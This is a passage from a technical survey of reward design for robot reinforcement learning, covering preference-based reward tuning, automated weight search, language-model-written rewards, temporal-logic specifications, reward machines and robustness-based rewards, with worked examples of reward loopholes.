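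Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The test favoured the coefficient because the same task metric produced the "expert" ranking and determined which agents were better.

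*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using an expert's preferences between pairs of landings. Five received the return of each landing, and the other six also received the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target pad in 20% of trials for the first group and 63% for the second, but the groups were very small and results varied widely within them. The second group adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, and its agents still did worse than those trained on the simulator's standard reward, which succeeded every time.

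The 2026 study therefore also used a program to choose the weights. The program replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns and adjusted the weights to increase it. The program used 148 of the expert's preferences and produced rewards with an average success rate of 70%.

The quality of a reward learned this way depends on the preferences and the trajectories behind them. If none of the ranked trajectories includes a robot loitering near its goal, a reward that encourages loitering can still score 1. If the person ranks the wrong behaviour highly, the program will learn to reward it. Muslimani and colleagues demonstrated this in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* by deliberately using preferences for "aggressive" driving that favoured more collisions and more time off the track. The learned collision penalty was close to zero, compared with 0.5 in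 the standard reward. The cars crashed more often than they did with the standard reward, but their finishing position didn't improve significantly.

### Searching for weights automatically

Designers can also automate the trial and error. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, did this for a wheeled robot that had to reach goals in office buildings. The designer chooses the terms of the reward and a separate measure of success, and a program searches for the weights:

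1. The program picks a weight for each term, at random at first and later guided by earlier results.
2. It trains a robot on the resulting reward and measures how often the robot reaches its goal.
3. After 1,000 such trials, it keeps the reward whose robot arrived most often.
4. It then fixes that reward and runs a similar search over the size of the neural network, this time keeping the network that earns the highest return.

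Each robot took about 12 hours to train, and training 1,000 of them took 12 days even with 100 running at once. In the training building, the robot trained with the chosen reward scored 0.90 on the measure of success, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned robot. Its advantage was much smaller in three new buildings, where it succeeded 89% of the time and the hand-tuned robot 86.5%, although the hand-tuned robot took longer, twirling paths.

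The measure of success counted only arrivals, so a collision mattered only if it stopped the robot from arriving. The search chose a weight of 16.081 for arriving and −0.120 for colliding, so one arrival offsets 134 collisions. In a second task, following a path, the same method chose a collision weight of −34.158. The search selected these weights because they helped the robot learn, and they don't measure how bad a collision is. It would be a mistake to reuse them for another robot or read them as a statement of acceptable risk.

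The search also judges a reward by how one learner behaves when trained on it, so it can select a reward whose highest-scoring behaviour is not the intended one. At each step, the chosen reward adds 0.671 for each metre between the robot and the nearest obstacle, and subtracts 0.333 for each metre to the goal and a fixed 0.446. A robot standing one metre from the goal and two metres from the nearest obstacle would earn 0.56 per step, or about 280 over a 500-step episode without discounting. If arriving ends the episode, the robot would earn far more by waiting there than the 16 points it gets for arriving. The trained robot still usually reached the goal, but one trained with a different learner might not.

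The last step of the search adds to this risk because it selects networks by return rather than by how often the robot arrives. If the reward has a loophole, the search will favour a network that exploits it. Booth and colleagues also point out that the best reward depends on the learner, so fixing the reward first and then changing the network may miss better combinations of the two.

### Rewards written by language models

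A language model that writes the whole reward as code can add a term that the designer forgot, which a weight search can't do. Eureka, a system from 2023, trains a policy on each reward that the model writes and uses the results to guide the next attempt. *REvolve* (2024) applies a similar process to driving, but uses human feedback to score the policies and guide the model's revisions.

Training a policy for every proposal is expensive. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduce the cost for a robot moving through crowds by testing most proposals more cheaply:

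1. A language model writes eight rewards, starting from a simple one with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for colliding and a term for distance to the goal.
2. The program uses each reward to rank ten recorded trajectories in each of 100 scenes, and compares the result with a ranking based on fixed rules. The model then revises and combines the rewards over ten rounds. No training is necessary at this stage, so a round takes only minutes.
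3. The program trains a small policy on each reward for 8,000 steps and reports measures such as success and collisions to the model, which edits the code. This repeats 16 times.
4. The last three rounds use full training runs of 10 million steps.

Zhao and colleagues compared the final reward with a hand-written one from an earlier system, CrowdNav++, in the harder of two test settings, where simulated pedestrians could change their destinations. They used the same network and training procedure for both rewards.

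| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time spent in pedestrians' predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

With EvoNav's reward, the robot reached its goal more often and collided less, but it spent nearly twice as much time getting in people's way. In the easier setting, that time almost tripled, from 3.1% to 8.9%. Zhao and colleagues say the robot stays farther from groups of people, which may be true of the scene they illustrate but doesn't fit these averages.

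The fixed rules in step 2 may be partly responsible. They put success first, then progress, then collisions, and they ignore intrusions into people's paths. A reward could therefore do well at this stage without discouraging intrusions. If the rules apply strictly in that order, they also rank a robot that crashes halfway above one that never sets out, which is the error Knox and colleagues found in seven of nine driving rewards. Later rounds could correct this, since the model then receives the results of actual training, but those rounds start from rewards the rules have already selected.

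*Large Reward Models* (2026) replaces hand-written reward code with a model that understands images and scores a robot's progress from individual camera frames. The robot then learns to produce images that the model scores highly. If the model mistakes a hand in front of an object for a grasp, as the human judges of the simulated claw did, the robot can learn to put its hand there without grasping the object.

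Seven of Knox and colleagues' eight checks still apply when the reward comes from an automated search, preferences or a language model. The exception is the check for trial-and-error design, although a search can overfit in the same way. If the reward is code, the designer can calculate the returns for arriving, crashing and standing still without training anything, but if it is an image model, the designer has to record each outcome and run the model on the frames.

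## Stating the task in temporal logic and automata

Some ordinary tasks cannot be expressed as a reward on the robot's state, however much the designer adjusts it. Suppose the storeroom has a crossroads, with place A at the end of the east aisle, B at the end of the west and C at the end of the north. The robot enters from the south and has to visit A, then B, then C.

At the crossroads, the robot should go east if it has just come in from the south, but west if it has already been to A and come back. A policy that assigns one move to each cell can't do both, just as it can't for the robot fetching a parcel from a dead-end aisle.

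A reward that depends only on the robot's position cannot make visiting A, B and C in the right order better than every alternative. The tours A, B, C and B, A, C make the same moves between cells in a different order, so without discounting, every such reward gives them the same return. Discounting can break this tie. But with discounting and no time limit, there is always an optimal policy that assigns one fixed move to each cell. No such policy completes the tour, so the tour can at best tie with a policy that fails.

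Patrolling has the same problem. If a single corridor joins two rooms, a robot halfway along it must remember which room it just visited so that it can head for the other. If a second corridor joins them, the robot can patrol in a loop without remembering anything, so the need for memory depends on the floor plan as well as the task. Balakrishnan and colleagues give sequences and patrols as typical tasks for which state-based rewards are unsuitable.

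### Tasks that no state-based reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this limit in general. They considered three ways a designer might define a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward has to give all of them the same return and every other policy a lower one.
- A ranking of policies, which can separate excellent policies from good ones and from ones to avoid.
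- A ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For example, the designer might want the robot to reach its goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, an intermediate point within 20.

For each definition, some tasks in some environments provably have no state-based reward. An environment with two states and two actions is enough to produce such a task. For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions and must turn left at exactly one of them. At the first junction it earns a reward of *a* for turning left and *b* for turning right, and at the second it earns *c* for left and *d* for right.

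| Turns | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Yes | a + d |
| Right, left | Yes | b + c |
| Left, left | No | a + c |
| Right, right | No | b + d |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable returns therefore can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. Discounting multiplies c and d by γ, but the two sums remain equal.

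Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then north and east are equally good moves in each cell, so a robot that mixes them is also optimal.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so requiring one policy to have a higher return than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can solve these inequalities together. For a set of acceptable policies, it's enough to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

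They ran this algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, though, so these shares don't show how often the problem arises in navigation.

### How far memory helps

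At the second junction, the robot only needs to remember which way it turned at the first. If its state includes that turn, the designer can reward the second turn only when it differs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved their counterexample by extending the state in this way.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a designer's preferences match some state-based reward, with a discount that may vary between transitions, if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. Under the fifth, which is new, putting the same first step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference in their value but can't reverse which is better. The junction task breaks this condition, because turning right is better after a left turn and worse after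 a right turn.

Memory doesn't help with preferences that break the other four. Suppose a robot makes one trip a day and may collide on at most 1% of days. A fast route leads to a collision on 2% of trips, and a slow one never does, so the slow route is better. If the robot instead stays parked on a randomly chosen half of days, the fast route causes a collision on only 1% of days, which is within the limit, so it becomes better. Average returns can't reverse like this, because mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change their order. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a task with such a limit can't always be turned into a single reward.

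Several rewards used together can express tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be described by some combination of state-based rewards. But most learning algorithms maximise a single reward.

A designer could also store the robot's whole history in its state. However, a robot with four moves has over a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn from rewards on whole histories. Most tasks need far less memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and is still waiting. The robot needs just one yes-or-no value to remember whether someone is waiting. For longer tasks, a designer can state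 them in temporal logic and let a program work out what the robot has to remember.

### Writing a task as a formula

Linear temporal logic starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at A". It combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with four operators about time:

- Next p, written X p, means that p is true at the following step.
- Eventually p, written F p, means that p is true now or at some later step.
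- Always p, written G p, means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p until q, written p U q, means that q is true now or at some later step, and that p is true at every step before that.

Four robot tasks then look like this:

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reach the dock | F dock |
| Reach the dock without touching a shelf on the way | (not shelf) U dock |
| Visit A, then B, then C | F (A and F (B and F C)) |
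| Patrol rooms A and B for ever | G (F A) and G (F B) |

The patrol formula requires that, at every step, a visit to A and a visit to B still lie ahead. The "next" operator, X, is useful for immediate reactions. For example, G (not bump or X reverse) requires the robot to back away on the step after any bump.

To write the formula, the designer has to settle details that the English description leaves open. The formula for visiting A, B and C lets the robot pass through B on its way to A, as long as it returns to B afterwards. If the robot must stay out of B until it has visited A, the designer adds "and (not B) U A".

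*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) translates several standard learning problems into temporal logic. Balancing a pole becomes "always not dropped", and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there becomes "eventually always upright". According to *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), most work that derives rewards from logic now uses a version of temporal logic for finite sequences, which suits training episodes that end.

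### Labels

The formula mentions A and the dock, but the robot's state may contain only coordinates or sensor readings. A labelling function connects the two. It is a set of detectors that report, after each move, which of the simple statements are true.

In a grid, a detector can look up the cell in a list. Jiang, Coogan and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Multi-task Legged Navigation*, do much the same for a simulated hopping robot by dividing the floor into labelled rectangles. Other detectors check several conditions. In an example from Olivieri and colleagues, a warehouse robot has to pick up a particular box, and the statement "the robot is at the box" is true only if the robot is within a set distance of the box, the box has the right identification code, and the box weighs less than 10 units.

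Programmers usually write such detectors by hand, separately from the formula. Olivieri and colleagues argue that this makes errors more likely, makes the detectors hard to reuse and hides part of the task from anyone reading the formula. They extend the logic so the designer can write the distance, code and weight conditions in the formula itself, and a general-purpose solver checks them. This removes much of the hand-written code, but the robot still needs accurate measurements of its position and the box's weight.

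### From formula to reward

Suppose the robot must now visit A and then B, and must never enter C, where there is a spill. The designer and a program derive the reward in four steps.

1. The designer writes the formula (not C) U (A and ((not C) U B)). In words, the robot avoids C until it reaches A, and from there avoids C until it reaches B.
2. A program converts the formula into an automaton with four memory states: Start, A visited, Done and Failed. Done is the accepting state, which means that the robot has completed the task.
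3. The program combines the automaton with the robot's decision problem to form the product model. Each state of this model is a pair, made up of the robot's cell and the current memory state.
4. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it first enters the accepting state, and 0 at every other step.

The automaton changes its memory state according to the label of the cell the robot has just entered:

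| Memory state | At A | At B | At C | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A visited | Start | Failed | Start |
| A visited | A visited | Done | Failed | A visited |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The floor is just as slippery in the product model, so the chance of reaching each next cell is unchanged. The label of that cell then determines the next memory state. Pairing 36 cells with four memory states gives 144 pairs, but Done and Failed end the episode, so the robot needs moves for only 72. At the crossroads, its table can now contain "east" for Start and "west" for A visited. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) prove in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* that a policy can pursue such a task optimally using only the current pair.

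In this formula, "never C" applies only until the robot reaches B. If the robot also had to avoid C afterwards, a later visit would turn success into failure, so the program could not give the reward until the end of the episode.

### Why the return equals the chance of success

Suppose every episode ends after a finite number of steps and there is no discounting. An episode that satisfies the formula enters Done exactly once, so its return G is 1. Any other episode has a return of 0. If a policy satisfies the formula with probability P, its average return is

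E[G] = 1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P

The policy with the highest average return is therefore the one most likely to complete the task. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove the same result with a fixed positive reward in place of 1. This change multiplies every policy's average return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Here, completing the task means completing it within the time limit, so the robot's state should include the remaining time. Discounting breaks the equality because it makes an early success worth more than a late one. Endless tasks such as patrolling need a different argument.

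The equality also depends on giving the reward only once. Adalat and Belardinelli describe a simple version that gives 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. This makes no difference if the episode ends when the automaton reaches that state, but if episodes always run for 200 steps, a less reliable policy can have a higher return. A policy that finishes on step 100 in 90% of episodes would earn about 91 on average, while one that finishes on step 20 in only 60% of episodes would earn about 109.

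### Which failures this removes

When the task is stated in temporal logic, a robot can no longer gain by collecting a reward repeatedly. For example, the formula "F dock" means "eventually reach the dock", so the robot receives 1 for arriving and 0 for stepping back and forth.

The reward also contains no distances, so a robot behind a wall isn't penalized for moving away from its goal. It has no time penalty that the robot could avoid by crashing. Because the terms for progress, shelves and arrival are no longer traded off against each other, a badly chosen weight can't make standing still score higher than making a delivery. If the formula forbids entering C, progress can't make up for entering it.

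These advantages come from scoring every episode as a success or a failure, which also discards distinctions a designer may care about. A robot that crashes and one that never sets out both earn 0. A robot that succeeds on one trip in a hundred and crashes on the rest therefore has a higher average return than a parked one. In the earlier calculation of acceptable risk, the break-even chance of success under this reward is zero. The designer can penalize or limit crashes, but then has to choose a number again.

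The reward also doesn't favour smooth or short routes over others that succeed equally often. Jiang and colleagues handle such preferences separately. They state the hopping robot's mandatory tasks in temporal logic and its optional exploration as an ordinary reward, then plan on a product model that includes both. They prove a trade-off between the number of steps the robot takes to finish its mandatory tasks and the optional reward it collects.

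The formula also does not help with anything the designer forgot to mention, such as oil on the floor. And the reward is sparse, so learning can be very slow.

### Reward machines

A designer can also write the automaton directly, without a formula, and attach rewards to it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues call this a reward machine in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their office example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot gets the coffee. In that state, reaching the office earns a reward of 1. If the robot ever steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a state where the robot can earn no more reward.

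Machines can also contain loops and branches. A machine for patrolling A, B, C and D has four states in a ring and gives a reward of 1 for each completed lap. One for delivering both coffee and mail has two branches, so the robot can collect them in either order.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each machine state as a record of the robot's progress towards its goal. The reward then depends only on the robot's state and the machine's state, so ordinary learning algorithms still work. A machine with one state can express any state-based reward, and larger machines can express rewards that depend on a fixed amount of memory about the past. Because they can't count without limit, a machine can require three visits to A, with a state for each visit, but can't require equal numbers of visits to A and B if there is no upper limit on those numbers.

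An automaton made from a formula is a simple reward machine that rewards only success. Writing the machine by hand lets the designer assign different rewards to different outcomes, but it also brings back some of the risks of hand-written rewards. If the reward machine for the coffee task gave a reward for picking up coffee and returned to its first state whenever the robot put the cup down, the robot could keep earning rewards by picking up the same cup again and again.

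### Learning from one move several times

The designer knows the rules of the machine, so the learner can use them too. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a method that learns from each move once for every memory state:

1. The robot makes a move and observes its new position and the label there.
2. For each memory state, the program works out which memory state would have come next and what reward the robot would have received.
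3. The learner updates its estimates with all of these experiences, only one of which actually happened.

Suppose the robot in the task with A, B and C enters B before visiting A. It earns nothing, and the memory state stays at "Start". But if the memory state had been "A visited", the same move would have completed the task and earned 1. The learner can therefore learn how to reach B before it has found A. Once it finds A, it already knows part of the remaining route.

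The invented experiences are accurate because the memory state doesn't affect how the robot moves. For the same reason, Q-learning with this method still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every combination of environment state and memory state. The method requires an algorithm that, like Q-learning, can learn from moves it wouldn't have chosen. The 2018 version used the same idea but kept a separate set of estimates for each memory state, which makes no difference when the estimates are stored in a table.

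### Results with reward machines

In the 2018 experiments, the robot had four tasks to learn in the office grid, including a patrol and a coffee delivery. When it reused experience, it quickly learned to do all four optimally. Ordinary Q-learning on the product model didn't find an optimal policy within the 50,000 training steps.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also compared it with hierarchical learning, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal and another to choose between them. The hierarchical method learned quickly but settled on worse policies. A policy trained only to get coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

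The 2020 experiments repeated this comparison on more tasks and added a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. In one task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as possible. By the end of training, it averaged about nine laps with reused experience and about six with the hierarchical method. The learner that reused experience slowed down before each turn, while the hierarchical learner ran to each point at full speed and overshot.

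In another task, the robot had to run past several markers and earned its main reward only at the last one. The hierarchical learner did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps, because it also received a reward for each marker on the way. Reusing experience by imagining the robot in a different memory state helped only in some runs. This added reward only when the robot was already at the last marker, so the reward stayed almost as sparse as before.

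Reusing experience also takes more computing, since a table-based learner makes one update per memory state after every move, though Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a program can make these updates in parallel. These results all come from grids and simulations with reliable labels. They are good evidence that the machine's structure speeds up learning, but the experiments didn't test whether designers make fewer mistakes with machines than with ordinary rewards.

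### Using one specification in several environments

Littman and colleagues argue that rewards are hard to carry over from one environment to another, even when the task stays the same. In their example, adapted here to the delivery robot, the robot can take two routes to the dock. On the first, it always scrapes a shelf once before arriving. On the second, it gets stuck against a shelf forever with probability p, and otherwise arrives without touching anything. The designer wants the best chance of arriving without touching a shelf, so the second route is better whenever p is below 1.

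Suppose arriving earns 1, each step against a shelf subtracts r, and γ is 0.8. Counting from the step on which the robot might first touch a shelf, the returns are

first route: −r + 0.8

second route: 0.8(1 − p) − pr/(1 − 0.8)

The second route has the higher return if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. Raising the penalty makes matters worse, because getting stuck incurs it repeatedly while a scrape incurs it once. A designer who tuned the reward on a floor with p = 0.1 would get the wrong route on a more slippery floor with p = 0.3.

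The formula "(not shelf) U dock" gives the right answer on both floors. Its automaton records whether the robot has touched a shelf, so the first route earns nothing and the second earns a positive return for any p below 1. A hand-written reward could give the same result here if the episode ended at the first contact, as it does for collisions with the pedestrian reward. This works because ending the episode is a simple form of memory.

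Abel and colleagues prove a related result for state-based rewards in general. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So a designer who doesn't know which building the robot will work in may be unable to write one reward that suits every possibility. A formula avoids this problem because it defines success without reference to the floor plan. But the designer still has to set up the detectors for each new building, and the robot will usually have to learn a new policy there.

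## Dense rewards derived from a specification

A reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for everything else ranks policies by their chance of success. But a robot that has to visit three distant rooms in order may train for a long time before it earns any reward. Researchers have used two other kinds of information from the specification to reward a robot before it finishes. The specification's automaton records how many stages of the task remain, and its labels often depend on measurements, such as the distance to a room.

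### Counting the stages that remain

An automaton lends itself to potential-based shaping, because each memory state can have its own potential. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a potential of this kind that Lavaei and colleagues proposed in 2020. For each memory state q, a program counts the fewest transitions that lead from it to the accepting state. If n(q) is this count and N is the largest count in the automaton, the potential is

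Φ(q) = κ(n(start) − n(q))/N

for every unfinished state that can still lead to success, and 1 for the accepting state. The designer chooses the constant κ, and the reward for each move is the change in potential.

Suppose a robot has to visit A, then B, then C. The counts are 3 at the start, 2 after A and 1 after B. With κ = 0.9, the robot earns 0.3 for reaching A, 0.3 for reaching B and 0.4 for reaching C. It can collect each reward only once, because this automaton never returns to an earlier state.

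The robot still earns nothing between regions. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore reward it for reducing the remaining distance, which they estimate by adding the distance to the next region to the distance from there through the later regions to the end. If the robot is 4 steps from A, A is 7 steps from B and B is 6 steps from C, the remaining distance is 17. Each step towards A earns 1 and each step away loses 1. Completing the task also earns a fixed reward.

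A program calculates these distances from the conditions on the automaton's transitions, such as "x ≥ 22 and y ≥ 22". For regions larger than one cell, it finds the cell in either region that is farthest from the other region, and uses the distance from that cell to the nearest cell of the other region. This can overestimate how far the robot must travel, but in a task with a single fixed order, it prevents the remaining distance from rising when the robot enters the next region.

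### Tests on four grids

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the two potentials with the plain success reward on simulated grids. The robot could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay put, and one time in ten it slipped in an adjacent direction. The researchers trained each method five times and ran the policy 100 times at regular points during training.

In the simplest task, the robot had about 15 steps to reach a corner region of a 6-by-6 grid. With a reward based on the remaining distance, it learned to succeed every time, and sooner than with any other method. A reward that counted transitions did exactly as well as the plain success reward, because this task has only one region to reach and the count gives no signal until the robot has already succeeded.

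The difference was largest on a 25-by-25 grid where the robot had to visit three corner regions in order. It had learned nothing useful after 50,000 rounds of training with the success reward or the transition count, but found successful routes relatively quickly with the remaining distance. The transition count also did poorly on a patrol between two cells of a 4-by-4 grid.

In the last task, the robot could reach D either by visiting A and then B, or by visiting C. The route through C had fewer stages, so the transition count rewarded the robot for going to C but not for going to A. Walls made the route through C much longer, and the robot rarely learned to finish. The remaining-distance reward did much better because it favoured neither route. The plain success reward also did well because it didn't favour C.

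An automaton can mislead a robot much as straight-line distance does when a wall is in the way, because a route with fewer stages may still take longer. The remaining distance also ignores walls, and it worked here because the two routes happened to have about the same length when walls were ignored.

### The distance left when time runs out

Balakrishnan and colleagues state that their shaping leaves the most reliable policy optimal, citing the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. But their episodes have a time limit, and the remaining distance isn't zero when a robot runs out of time. Grześ described this leftover-potential problem in a paper they cite for their shaping method.

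Without discounting, and ignoring the starting distance, which is the same for every policy, the return is the success reward minus the distance left at the end. That distance is zero only if the robot succeeds. Suppose success earns 10, and compare two policies:

- One succeeds half the time and otherwise ends 10 steps away. It scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.
- The other succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends 1 step away. It scores 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

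The less reliable policy scores higher, so the invariance claim doesn't hold in general. It does hold if some policy always succeeds, because such a policy never has any distance left and no other policy can score higher. This may be why the tests didn't reveal the problem, at least on the 6-by-6 grid. The problem is more likely to matter when the deadline is tight or the route is risky.

Raising the success reward above 44 would put these two policies in the right order, but ordering policies with closer success rates would require a larger reward. Setting the remaining distance to zero when time runs out is the usual remedy and is more reliable. The formula also gives no finite distance for a "Failed" state, from which success is impossible. Setting that distance to zero preserves the best policy, but a robot with 17 steps still to go would then earn 17 for driving into a spill. Shaping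 had the same drawback on the lava grid.

The transition count has the same flaw. A robot that always visits A and B but never C earns 2κ/3, while a robot that completes the tour half the time and otherwise never reaches A earns 0.5 on average. If κ is above 0.75, the robot that never completes the tour has the higher return.

### Rewards along a planned route

A planner can supply a route around the walls, as it did for the street robot's checkpoints. Cai, Aasi and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Exploration*, use a sampling-based planner called RRT*. Their method has four steps:

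1. The planner searches over positions and memory states together and finds a short path that completes the whole task.
2. The program cuts this path wherever the memory state changes, so that each piece leads to one region.
3. It places small circles along each piece. The robot earns a reward when it enters a circle closer to the end of the piece than any it has already entered, and a much larger reward at the end. Hitting an obstacle loses reward.
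4. It trains a separate policy for each piece and runs these policies one after another.

The robot's state includes the most advanced circle it has reached, so the reward still depends only on the state. The robot can skip circles it can't reach, which matters because the planner accounts for the map but not for how the robot steers.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and quadrotor in spaces full of obstacles, with tasks that included visiting 12 regions in order. Over 200 trials, the trained policies succeeded nearly every time. Policies rewarded only for progress through the automaton never succeeded.

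A single policy trained with the same kind of reward along the whole path also never succeeded, so dividing the task was as necessary as the denser reward. The method's guarantee is weak because it ensures only that the chance of success is above zero. As with the street robot's checkpoints, the final reward must be large enough to outweigh those collected on the way.

### How well a path satisfies a formula

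Another source of dense rewards is the measurements behind the labels. Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic whose basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the dock is below 0.5 metres". Its operators can include time limits, such as "within 10 seconds". Each path has a robustness, which is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A program calculates it with a few rules:

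- An inequality scores the margin by which it holds. A robot 0.2 metres from the dock scores 0.3 for being within 0.5 metres.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Eventually" takes the highest score over the time allowed, and "always" takes the lowest.

Suppose the delivery robot must eventually come within 0.5 metres of the dock and always stay more than 0.3 metres from a spill. It drives past the spill in a straight line:

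| Moment | Distance to dock (m) | Dock score | Distance to spill (m) | Spill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −3.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Reaching the dock scores 0.3, the highest value in its column, and avoiding the spill scores 0.1, the lowest value in its column. The robustness of the whole task is the lower of these two scores, 0.1. If the robot had passed 0.2 metres from the spill, the robustness would have been −0.1, even though the robot still reached the dock.

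The score also measures how much error the path can tolerate. This path still satisfies the formula if disturbances change every distance by less than 0.1 metres. A robot that maximises robustness therefore tends to go deep into a target region instead of stopping at its edge. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) gives the example of a signal that has to enter the range between 5 and 10. Its scores at three moments are −1, 1 and 2, and its robustness is the highest of these, 2, which it reaches when it is closest to the middle of the range.

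### Learning from robustness

Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, while robustness is the highest or lowest score over a whole run. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, convert one into the other with an approximation:

max(r₁, …, rₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βr₁) + … + e^(βrₙ))

With a large β, the highest score dominates the sum. For scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and β = 50, the logarithm of the sum, divided by β, is 0.5 to many decimal places. For an "eventually" task, the robot therefore receives e^(βr) at each step. For an "always" task, it receives −e^(−βr), so the lowest score dominates. If r depends on several recent positions, the state includes all of them.

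Aksaray and colleagues compared this with a version that replaces r with 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In one test, the robot had seven steps to reach a corner of a 6-by-6 grid. Both versions succeeded almost every time, but the robot trained on robustness went farther into the corner, so its average robustness was 1.50, compared with 0.52 for the other version.

In the other test, the robot had to visit each of two cells in a 4-by-4 grid at least once in every two-step window. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in 93.6% of 500 runs, and the other policy succeeded in 73.2%. Aksaray and colleagues explain that robustness gives partial credit for near misses. Without partial credit, the robot is essentially searching at random until it first succeeds. The gap therefore reflects learning speed, and longer training might have narrowed it.

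In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used robustness as the reward and compared it with hand-written rewards for the same tasks. In simulation, the robot learned faster with robustness and ended with better policies. They also trained Baxter, a physical two-armed robot, to place toast. However, they judged the policies by robustness, which favoured their method because it maximises robustness directly. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that this reward requires the complete path, so the robot receives no feedback until the end of an episode.

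### Problems with a single score

A run's robustness score depends on a single moment. In the docking example, this is the third moment, so the robot could dock more precisely or stay farther from the spill at every other moment and still score 0.1. If it stopped a metre short of the dock, it would score −0.5, and giving the spill more room would not raise that score. A learner with only this score therefore gets little information about which of its moves were good.

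The measurements must also be on comparable scales. Suppose the robot has to reach the dock while staying below a speed limit. One path meets the distance condition by 0.1 metres and the speed condition by 0.2 metres per second, for a robustness of 0.1. A second path meets them by 0.3 and 0.15, for a robustness of 0.15, so it ranks higher. If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead, the first path scores 0.2 and the second 0.15, so the ranking reverses. Dividing each measurement by a typical value removes the dependence on units, but choosing that value is much like choosing a weight.

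High average robustness doesn't guarantee frequent success. One policy might succeed in every run with a robustness of 0.1. Another might succeed at 1.5 in a fifth of runs and fail at −0.1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 0.22, although it fails in 80% of runs. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do not maximise average robustness in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

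The exponential rewards that Aksaray and colleagues use can make this problem worse. Their proof assumes that the policy with the highest average sum of rewards also has the highest average logarithm of that sum, which is not generally true when outcomes are random. With β = 50, suppose one policy always scores 0.5 on an "eventually" task, while another scores 1 in one run out of a hundred and −1 in the rest. If each score counts once, the first earns about 7 × 10¹⁰ on average and the second about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the learner would choose the second, which fails 99% of the time. On an "always" task, the error is reversed, and the learner can choose a policy that always fails slightly over one that very rarely fails badly.

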